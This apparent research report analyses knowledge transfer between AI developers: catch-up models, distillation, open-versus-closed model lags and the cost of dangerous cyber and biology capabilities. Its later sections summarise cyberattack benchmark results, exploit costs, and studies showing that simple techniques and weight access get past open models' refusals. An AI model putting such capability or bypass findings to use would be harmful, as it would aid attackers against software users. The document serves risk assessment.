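"Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry" (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) measured how close companies were in technology by comparing the fields in which they held patents, and how close they were in the market by comparing the industries in which they sold. The two measures often differ. IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel all worked on similar technology, but IBM and Apple competed in personal computers while Intel and Motorola competed in semiconductors. Apple could therefore gain ideas from Intel's research without losing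 customers to Intel.

Bloom and colleagues used data on American companies from 1981 to 2001. When companies with technology similar to a firm's did more research, the firm's market value, patents and productivity all tended to rise. When companies selling in the same markets did more research, the firm's market value fell, while its patents and productivity generally stayed about the same. To check whether research caused these effects, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others.

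The knowledge effect was much larger than the effect of taking sales from rivals, and the total return to research was at least twice the return to the company that paid for it. In a simplified calculation from the 2010 draft by Bloom and colleagues, an extra dollar of research raises total output by about 39 cents, with 11 cents at the company itself and 28 cents at other companies that learn from it. The company's own return is about 20 cents, made up of the same 11 cents plus 9 cents of sales it takes from rivals. A fuller calculation, which allows for differences between companies, gives a total return of 38% and a company return of 20%. Bloom and colleagues consider these estimates more speculative than the finding that both effects exist, because the estimates depend on the exact form of the equations.

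The draft also gives mixed evidence on whether leaked knowledge makes recipients do more research. When companies with similar technology did more research, firms increased their own in some versions of the analysis, hardly changed it in others and reduced it in one. Firms more consistently increased their research when direct competitors did, but that effect was no longer statistically significant when Bloom and colleagues used the tax changes to isolate cause and effect. I would not put much weight on either finding.

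Anthropic and OpenAI have similar technology and many of the same customers. A leak between them helps the recipient and costs the sender sales, so both have a strong commercial reason to keep secrets. The same leak to a company that uses AI to design drugs would cost the sender much less. The total return measures only output, so a leak that helps a rival build a better model counts as a gain, however dangerous the model is.

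### How long a follower takes to catch up

None of these models includes calendar time, so a leader can't use them to estimate how long its advantage will last. Growth economists have an older equation that can be used for this. In the version Aghion and Jaravel describe, a country's productivity grows through its own innovation and through imitation, which closes part of the gap with the most productive country. A country that is far behind has more to copy, so it can grow faster.

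Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies an equation of this kind to AI. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted to know how long a leading country could pause AI development before a rival overtook it. In its simplest form, the equation is:

follower's progress per month = a + δG

In the equation, a is the progress the follower makes through its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Safety research does not appear in the equation, so by assumption, sharing it does not change the catch-up time.

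Suppose the leader stops when the gap is G₀. From then on the gap shrinks at the follower's speed, a + δG. Solving this equation gives the gap after t months:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when G(t) reaches zero. Let u = δG₀/a, which is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. Setting G(t) to zero and rearranging gives e^(δt) = 1 + u, so the catch-up time is:

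T = ln(1 + u) / δ

This is longer than the leader's original lead in months. Before the stop, a follower that keeps pace with the leader moves at a speed of a + δG₀, so its lag is G₀/(a + δG₀) months. After the stop, it can't keep up that speed, because there is less and less left to copy. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives:

catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

Gan's main example has a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, so the ratio is 2 and the equation gives u ≈ 3.9. When the leader stops, diffusion accounts for u/(1 + u), or about 80%, of the follower's progress.

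With the initial gap set at 100 points, the follower starts out gaining 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from the leader's research and 3.4 from its own. It closes 69 points in the first six months and the remaining 31 in the next six. By the end, it is gaining only the 3.4 points a month that come from its own research.

Gan says the 80% diffusion share is implied by the economic model and has not been measured directly. Both inputs come from the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, and both are judgments made for one such scenario. The project put the lead at four to eight months and the catch-up time at roughly 12 months. The same formula gives a diffusion share of 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. People can estimate the lead by comparing AI models, but nobody has observed the catch-up time because no leader has ever stopped.

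In the full version of the model, research speeds up as AI improves and compute grows. This version gives a similar diffusion share, 81%, with the follower closing 10.6% of the gap each month through diffusion. It also implies that the follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. That seems low if the follower is China, which 80,000 Hours estimates has about a sixteenth of American AI computing power. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a sixteenth of the compute should allow about a quarter of the leader's speed. When the follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed, which is close to this case, Gan's model gives a diffusion share of 61% and a catch-up time of about nine months. This check is crude because national totals include a lot of compute that nobody uses for frontier research, but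 it suggests that a diffusion share of 80% may be too high.

Gan also uses the model to compare ways of slowing the follower down. Halving the diffusion rate, for instance through better security, adds 2.9 months to the 12-month catch-up time. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, for instance by restricting its access to chips, adds 1.5 months. Gan treats these measures as separate, but Cohen and Levinthal's work suggests they are connected. In Gan's equation, a follower that did no research would still close a tenth of the gap every month. If followers need their own research to understand the leader's, a chip shortage would slow both their research and their learning from the leader, and the restriction would delay them by more than 1.5 months.

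If the leader moves at a steady speed v and the follower's own research moves at speed a, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ. In the 100-point example, halving the diffusion rate δ would eventually double the gap to 200 points. A follower that relied on diffusion alone could never overtake the leader, because it would have nothing left to copy once it drew level. If the leader's speed falls below a, the follower will eventually pass it.

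All of this assumes that capability can be measured on a scale where closing a tenth of the gap has a definite meaning. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether the gap closes at all can depend on the scale. It compares developers whose training budgets grow exponentially with developers whose budgets stay fixed, when both benefit from better algorithms and hardware. On any test with a maximum score, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing because both approach the maximum. But on many measures without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap lasts or keeps growing.

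Suppose a leader's model completes 99.9% of its tasks and a follower's completes 99%. The gap is less than one percentage point, but the follower's model fails ten times as often. The follower has practically caught up for a company that checks every piece of work, but may still be far behind for one that wants to leave the model running unsupervised for a week.

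## How much transferred knowledge raises general AI capability

Gan had to infer how much a follower learns from the leader, because it is hard to observe directly. Other researchers have used public records of models' scores, training compute and release dates. These records give a rough idea of how much shared knowledge helps, but they are much worse at showing who learned what from whom.

### Shared methods and compute

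*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tries to separate shared knowledge from compute. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one, the researchers took its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated its training compute from its number of parameters and the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text. They then fitted this equation:

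log-odds of score = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds are ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the score after a correction for guessing. The four parts after the constant β₀ mean the following:

- **Compute:** β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would take a model from 50% to about 69%.
- **Period:** how much better models have become at a given level of compute since the first year of the data, which the researchers treat as shared progress.
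- **Developer:** how much better one company's models are than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period, for example because of better data or engineering.
- **Model:** everything left over, such as tuning for a particular purpose.

To convert an effect into an equivalent multiple of compute, we divide it by β and raise 10 to the result. The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.692 and β is 0.789, so a developer in the first year would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.692/0.789)) to get the same score.

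This estimate measures the value of better methods to the average developer, which is not quite the same as what developers learned from each other. If ten companies found the same trick independently, it would count as shared progress. The estimate would also miss some real transfers, because Mertens and colleagues include the use of "teacher models" in developer effects. When a company improves by distilling a rival's model, the gain therefore appears to come from the company's own secret methods.

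The 7.5 figure also depends heavily on which models are in the sample. For the 122 models from ten major developers, the coefficients imply a gain of about 2.2 times, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. For the larger half of those models, they imply a gain of about 50 times. In the full sample, the whole gain had occurred by mid-2024. Much of it may have come from small developers learning what the large ones already knew, but the 50-fold gain among the larger models doesn't fit that explanation well.

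Compute explains 32% of the differences in score across all 809 models. Differences between developers explain about 14%, or 17% when the models whose compute is least certain are excluded, and as much as 34% in some smaller samples. Shared progress explains only 3% to 10%, partly because models released at the same time all benefit from it. Almost half of the variation in the full sample is specific to individual models. Even within one company, models near the top of the range use compute 41 times as efficiently as models near the bottom. What a rival gains from a leaked recipe may therefore depend a lot on which model the recipe is for.

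### Why shared knowledge matters more below the frontier

At the frontier, compute mattered far more than methods. The best model in the first year of the data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2. The added compute contributed 2.9 in log-odds, and shared progress contributed 0.7. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. They round these figures to 80–90% for the frontier.

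They also found that the compute in the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15% fell 50-fold between early 2023 and the end of the data. Shared progress was again worth 0.7, and developer effects were worth 0.8. With small developers included, the compute fell almost 8,000-fold.

Shared methods make a follower's compute 7.5 times as effective whether it is trying to reach a level that someone else has already reached or to catch up with the current leader, but they help more with the first goal. If the earlier level originally took 1,000 units of compute, it takes about 133 with the better methods, so a follower with 150 units can now reach it. The same methods make those 150 units equivalent to 1,125 units used with the old methods, which is very little compared with a leader that has gone from 1,000 units to 5 million in the meantime.

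The frontier result depends heavily on one uncertain number, GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published it, so the study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. That is eight times Epoch AI's own speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released later. GPT-4.5 also scored worse than that much compute would predict, which is consistent with the estimate being too high. When Mertens and colleagues removed estimates of this kind, the best late model was DeepSeek V3. Compute was still the biggest factor, but it contributed about twice as much as shared progress, down from four times as much with GPT-4.5.

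Shared progress had a larger effect when only mathematics was considered, cutting the compute needed for the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark by a factor of 11. The efficiency gap between a company's best and worst models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. The researchers suspect that some developers worked specifically on mathematics.

All these figures are for models that answer without reasoning at length first. The study leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because it has no data on the compute they use while reasoning. When they are included, progress at the frontier depends somewhat less on training compute.

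The omission matters more for models built since then. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict unseen text after pre-training. The figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Pre-training began improving again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI admits that the sample of test text was small.

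Developers have also shifted compute from pre-training to post-training. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training would fall from 67% to 7%. An equation based mainly on pre-training compute may therefore be a poor guide to what a leaked method is worth now. A good post-training method could be worth much more than 7.5 times, but using it may also take more compute than a follower has.

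### Innovating, copying and distilling

Epoch AI asked in April 2026 whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could keep up by using that compute better. Several Chinese companies are in roughly this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A method that helps both sides equally leaves the gap at tenfold, so a follower needs methods that help it more than they help the leader.

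A developer that is short of chips could try to invent better methods. It has a strong reason to save chips, and it can take more risks because it loses less when a training run fails. DeepSeek has produced several influential methods. But developers need compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and OpenAI and Google developed many of the biggest innovations, including reasoning models. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI thinks companies with more compute are more likely to innovate faster.

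Copying can be quick. AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the general design because DeepMind had not yet described the exact architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, with perhaps half the training compute. So knowing that such a system was possible, and roughly how it worked, was enough for a good team to match most of its performance.

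The first reasoning models were reproduced faster still. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI released o1, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch AI also reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. These times are measured from when the public learned of o1. If OpenAI had already kept o1 secret for ten months, as Buck and Anders count, R1 came about 14 months after OpenAI had o1. Both examples are also successes, and failed attempts tend to get less attention.

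Even instant copying would leave a follower behind the leader. If the follower learns a method on the day a model comes out and then needs three months to train its own, the leader has three more months to improve. MiniMax and Z.ai's heavy spending on experiments suggests that they don't get all their results from others. Leaders also copy followers, and Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap.

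Distillation looks more promising for the follower, because the follower benefits from the leader's spending on compute as well as its ideas. In the best-documented case, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, to pass some of the abilities of its own R1 model on to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table shows how R1 and four of these smaller models did on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

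| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled models needed at least 100 times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on MATH, but only several times less on GPQA Diamond. The smallest model scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH but less than half as high on GPQA Diamond.

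This is probably partly because a narrow test requires fewer facts and skills than a broad one. Many mathematics problems can be solved with a limited set of techniques, which a small model can learn from enough worked answers. Broad tests also require facts and skills that the worked answers don't cover. The student model has to get those from its own pre-training, and a small model has less room for them. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are distilled from larger ones, often recall facts less well than those models. A developer can also choose training examples to suit one test, which makes the saving on that test look larger than the general gain.

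Epoch AI found only patchy evidence on general gains from distillation. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its development, so it could have saved at most sixfold. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the full versions, yet in one comparison people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. Other tests show a bigger difference. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can save several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. A threefold saving, for example, would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to about 3.3-fold.

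A follower can collect plenty of data for distillation. At an assumed 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax may have collected roughly 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. But to reason well in many settings, a model usually also needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and the follower has to build and run that training itself. The leader can also withhold its best model from the public.

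Some followers seem to be doing much of the work themselves. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, the newsletter Interconnects argued that distillation from closed American models had contributed a relatively small amount at most. This judgement is based on the model's quality, since Moonshot's training data are private.

### How far behind the followers are

In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The four-month figure is the average gap between the two dates. This method somewhat favors open models, because a closed model that is only slightly ahead doesn't count as ahead. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

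The most recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), measures the time between the release of an open model's weights and the earlier release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high. The lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which shows no steady trend. By 3 December the best open-weight model was about three months behind on this index.

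American open-weight models are further behind. The best of them, Ergo, was 175 days behind when Amazon released it on 1 December. Amazon can buy far more chips than Moonshot, so compute is not the only thing that decides how close a follower gets. However, Amazon's buying power doesn't show how much compute it used for Ergo.

Estimates of this kind of lag can vary widely for the same model. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, put DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind on one popular index, the smallest lag recorded on that index. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put it about eight months behind.

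The choice of tests could explain much of this. *How far behind are open models?* uses nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. This difference could be because their developers tune them for well-known tests, though the private tests may also cover harder or different skills. The gap has been especially wide in cyberattack capability, as Shen reported for Kimi K3.

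Percentage gaps are no more consistent. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model was 3% behind the American leader on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). About a month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores of 47 for the best Chinese model and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 on another index, a gap of 28%. Anthropic had released a better model in between, but the tests also differ, and gaps on LiveBench shrink as scores approach the maximum.

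METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's data and found that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. It also found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year. Mozilla advocates open models, and other people's trend lines give different results. In the same year, Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

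### Why a steady lag does not measure transfer

A follower can stay a few months behind the leader for years without relying on the leader's research. Suppose a leader gains 2 points a month and a follower stays 8 points, or four months, behind. The follower is also gaining 2 points a month, and those points could all come from copying or all come from its own work. The difference would only become obvious if the leader stopped improving. A follower doing its own research at that pace would then catch up in four months, while one that only copied would slow down, as in Gan's model.

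Followers also buy or rent more chips each year. Epoch AI guesses that the lag between Chinese and American models has been fairly stable because the gap in total compute has been too, although data on total compute are poor. If that's right, the lag would look much the same even if transfers were small.

The effect of staff movement is just as hard to infer from the lag. According to Qian, of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin (roughly, those born or trained in China) who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. That suggests no mass return of expertise to China. But those who did return include the head of Moonshot and Tencent's chief AI scientist, and a few such people might bring back a lot of expertise.

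Leaders also affect the measured lag by choosing when to release their models. Raschka counts only public models and warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a leader waits six months to release a model instead of two, the follower's lag appears four months shorter, even though the follower has not improved. OpenAI's pre-training figures include an unreleased model that is well ahead of GPT-6.2, according to thezvi.

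A sudden change in just one of these factors would be better evidence of transfer's effect than the size of the lag. In autumn 2026, Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation and American companies hid more of their models' reasoning, which made it harder for Chinese developers to distil American models. Tom's Hardware reported estimates that the Chinese lag could grow from three to six months to about nine. But the United States was also tightening its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in Asia, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. If the lag does reach nine months, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing access to Claude's answers from that of having less access to chips.

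## How transfer lowers the cost of particular dangerous capabilities

A follower can acquire a dangerous capability while still far behind the leader, so the risk from a transfer depends partly on how much it lowers the cost of that capability.

### A general base and a specific step

The cost has roughly two parts:

cost of a dangerous capability = cost of the general base + cost of the specific step

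Building a dangerous capability takes a strong model, the skill to train it further, and whatever makes that model good at the dangerous task, such as extra data, practice tasks or tools. A developer that already has the model and the skill, usually because it needed them for its ordinary products, pays only for the task-specific part.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the base costs $100 million and the specific step costs $10 million. A weak recipient has to pay for both, while a strong recipient already has the base. The table shows what each still has to spend, in millions of dollars.

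| What reaches the recipients | Weak recipient | Strong recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 110 | 10 |
| A result that halves the cost of the base | 60 | 10 |
| A result that halves the cost of the specific step | 105 | 5 |
| The base itself, as an open-weight model | 10 | 10 |
| The open-weight base and the cheaper specific step | 5 | 5 |

A cheaper base helps the weak recipient most. With $70 million, the weak recipient can afford the capability if the cost of the base is halved, but not if only the cost of the specific step is halved. The strong recipient already has the base, so it saves money only when the specific step gets cheaper, and halving the cost of that step halves what it has to spend.

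A published method for the specific step can also become more dangerous later. A weak recipient with $8 million can't use the method until someone releases a suitable base model, but then it can afford everything it needs. A developer deciding whether to publish such a method would therefore have to guess how good open models will become.

The two costs are related, because a better base model tends to make the specific step cheaper, and a good enough one might make that step unnecessary. A free base model is also of little use to a recipient with nobody who can train it further.

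In August 2026, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by giving its predecessor, GLM-5.2, more training, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. As part of this training, the model practised cyber tasks in controlled environments, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, the score on ExploitBench, which tests attack development, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

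Z.ai wanted a model that was better at finding flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them improved more than Z.ai intended. Its developers could not build enough practice environments themselves, so they had AI agents build some, which is one way a good base model lowers the cost of training for a specific capability. Z.ai has not published the cost of the training, which also covered ordinary programming, so outsiders cannot tell how much the cyber training cost.

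### How far behind open models are in cyberattacks

Researchers have measured cyberattack skill better than any other dangerous capability. They mostly measure how long followers take to reach a given level, not what it costs them.

The most detailed comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually require more than ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best American models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

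AISI also counted how many steps of a 32-step attack the models completed in a simulated corporate network. The whole attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier when it was released. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. A model may also get stuck because it is bad at carrying out long plans, rather than because it is bad at hacking.

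Together the tests show a lag of four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns that these figures do not predict how soon open models will match the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The American government's testers also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cyber skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its overall ability level with a model from December 2025, a lag of six months. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in this dangerous skill than in general ability, while the reverse was true of Kimi K3. NIST reports that on the simulated network Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. ExploitBench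 gives partial credit, and Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever running arbitrary code on the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The most recent estimate is from October. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, uses an index that Epoch AI builds from many cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

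Much of the difference between Barry's lag of six to seven months and the shorter one AISI found comes from their starting dates. Barry counts back from October, and AISI from the day the open model came out. Counting back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, the index gives a lag of four to five months. That is close to the American government testers' estimate of about four months, reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

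In a separate study, the safety research firm Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts to estimate that the best open model lags the best closed one by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the length of the tasks models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. On that trend, the best open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one can.

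These estimates could be wrong in either direction. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. *How far behind are open models?* adds that testers often run Chinese models through other companies' services, which may degrade them and make the gap look larger. But memorised code can make a model look better than it is. In one test of finding software flaws, the security firm Irregular found that code GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successes the firm examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The model might do worse on software it has never seen.

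### What it costs to use the capability

Developing a capability is a one-time cost, but each attempt to use it costs more money. A leaked training method mainly lowers the cost of development, though some methods also make the finished model cheaper to run. Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can use the model without paying almost any of the development cost.

AISI calculated the cost of use from the developers' advertised prices. The table compares each open model with a closed model of similar ability on the narrow tasks. Each run on the simulated network used 100 million tokens.

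| Models compared | Run on the simulated network | Narrow task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

Comparing the price per run can mislead, because DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get nearly as far into the network as Opus 4.5 did. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper on the tasks that both models always solved, which is a fairer comparison, but those tasks are bound to be fairly easy. On hard tasks, failed runs can account for most of the spending. A $46 run that works one time in ten would cost an average of $460 per success, while an $85 run that works six times in ten would cost about $142.

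A larger token budget can partly make up for a weaker model. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. This has limits, at least for now. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the simulated attack, then got stuck with plenty of its budget left.

Heavy spending can also produce results that look like those of a more capable model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the number of serious software flaws recorded by 21 organisations, which was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had just given selected defenders access to Mythos Preview and promised them up to $100 million of free use. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

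Two tests give an idea of what a working attack costs with an open model. In one, Anthropic's researchers had a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combine two known flaws into an attack, using $20.40 of model use, eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). In the other, GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six releases of Firefox, working from security fixes that had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 each (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). Specialists designed both tests, and a novice might have paid more or failed.

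### The loss of safeguards

A company that runs its model as a service can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. When it releases the weights, it permanently gives up these options, as AISI points out. The model may still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training.

The refusals did little to slow the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the narrow tasks, but AISI easily got past this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Kumari reports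 that Anthropic's researchers also weakened the model's refusals while keeping most of its ability. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the government tests of GLM-5.2 support it.

The harm from a transfer depends a good deal on what the recipient does with its model. If Z.ai had offered GLM-5.3 only as a hosted service, any borrowed research in it would have strengthened Z.ai without giving others a model they could modify. Axios reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety testing and acknowledged that it could not control how people used them afterwards.

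Easier access to cyber capabilities also helps defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after guardrails stopped American models from helping. Defenders with early access to the best closed models can also prepare before similar models spread. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, and that they had about five months before Anthropic judged that similarly capable models were available to everyone else.

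### Whether transfer explains the short lags

As with the general lags, none of these tests shows how much a follower learned from others. GLM-5.3's improvement came from extra training that Z.ai ran itself, possibly with borrowed methods. Every developer learned from Anthropic's announcement in April that a model could build complete attacks on its own. That is useful to know, but Z.ai was trying to build a better programming model and might have taken much the same path anyway. The tests are much better evidence about the effects of releasing finished models, because someone who could never have trained GLM-5.3 can now use it for the price of running it.

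### Biology

Nobody seems to have published comparable measurements for biology, either the lag in months or the cost per completed task. The closest work is tests of knowledge and planning. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, assessed GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and compared it with leading open and closed models. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on a test of practical virology, higher than any of the human experts who took it. These scores were taken at a single point in time, so they don't measure how long an open model would need to catch up.

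Refusals make test scores hard to compare. One older Claude model refused more than 90% of the questions on a test about dangerous pathogens, so its high score on the rest may mean little. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were right.

Biological attacks also require laboratory work, a cost that software attacks mostly lack. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the gap between what AI can work out on a computer and what people can carry out in a laboratory as a significant constraint. Suppose that the physical work adds $200 million to the invented example. The weak recipient then pays $310 million, and halving the cost of the base reduces that by 16%, compared with 45% without the physical work. NTI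 also expects a shortage of biological data to widen the divide between open and proprietary models. If so, a follower that learned a leader's training methods might still lack the data to use them on.

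## Whether general and specific effects can be separated in AI

AI models tend to get better at most things at once. This makes it hard for a developer to share research safely, by passing on only results that make a rival's models better at medicine or office work but no better at breaking into computers. Splitting the cost of a dangerous capability into a general base and a specific step makes such selective sharing sound possible, but a result that makes the base cheaper usually makes the model better at the dangerous task too. Test scores alone rarely show how much of the improvement was general.

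### One number behind many scores

Epoch AI's general capability index combines 41 tests into a single number for each model. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the score to expect from a model with a given index value. This is a one-factor model, because one number is supposed to account for all the scores. In terms of log-odds, and with a term u added for whatever the single number misses, it looks like this:

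log-odds of score = s × (G − d) + u

G is the model's general capability, d is the test's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores on it rise with capability. The term u covers anything specific to this model on this test, such as extra practice at hacking.

Suppose a follower scores 27% on a hacking test, receives a research result from a leader and then scores 73%. Its log-odds have risen from −1 to 1. If s is 1, the scores would be the same whether G rose by 2, u rose by 2, or each rose by 1.

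Other tests help to some extent. If the follower had scored 50% on a general test that also has an s of 1, its score on that test would now be 88% if only G had risen, 50% if only u had risen, and 73% if both had. But this works only with the right value of s for the hacking test. If that value is 2, a rise of 1 in G explains the whole improvement, and a general score of 73% is no longer evidence of a specific effect. The developer may also have trained for the general test, in which case the rise in that score doesn't reflect G alone.

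A single number describes real test scores fairly well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one weighted sum of scores accounts for about half the variation between models. All the weights are positive, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. A second, much weaker pattern picks out models that are good at working as agents but worse at vision and mathematics. The five models that fit it best are all versions of Claude. Any further patterns look like noise.

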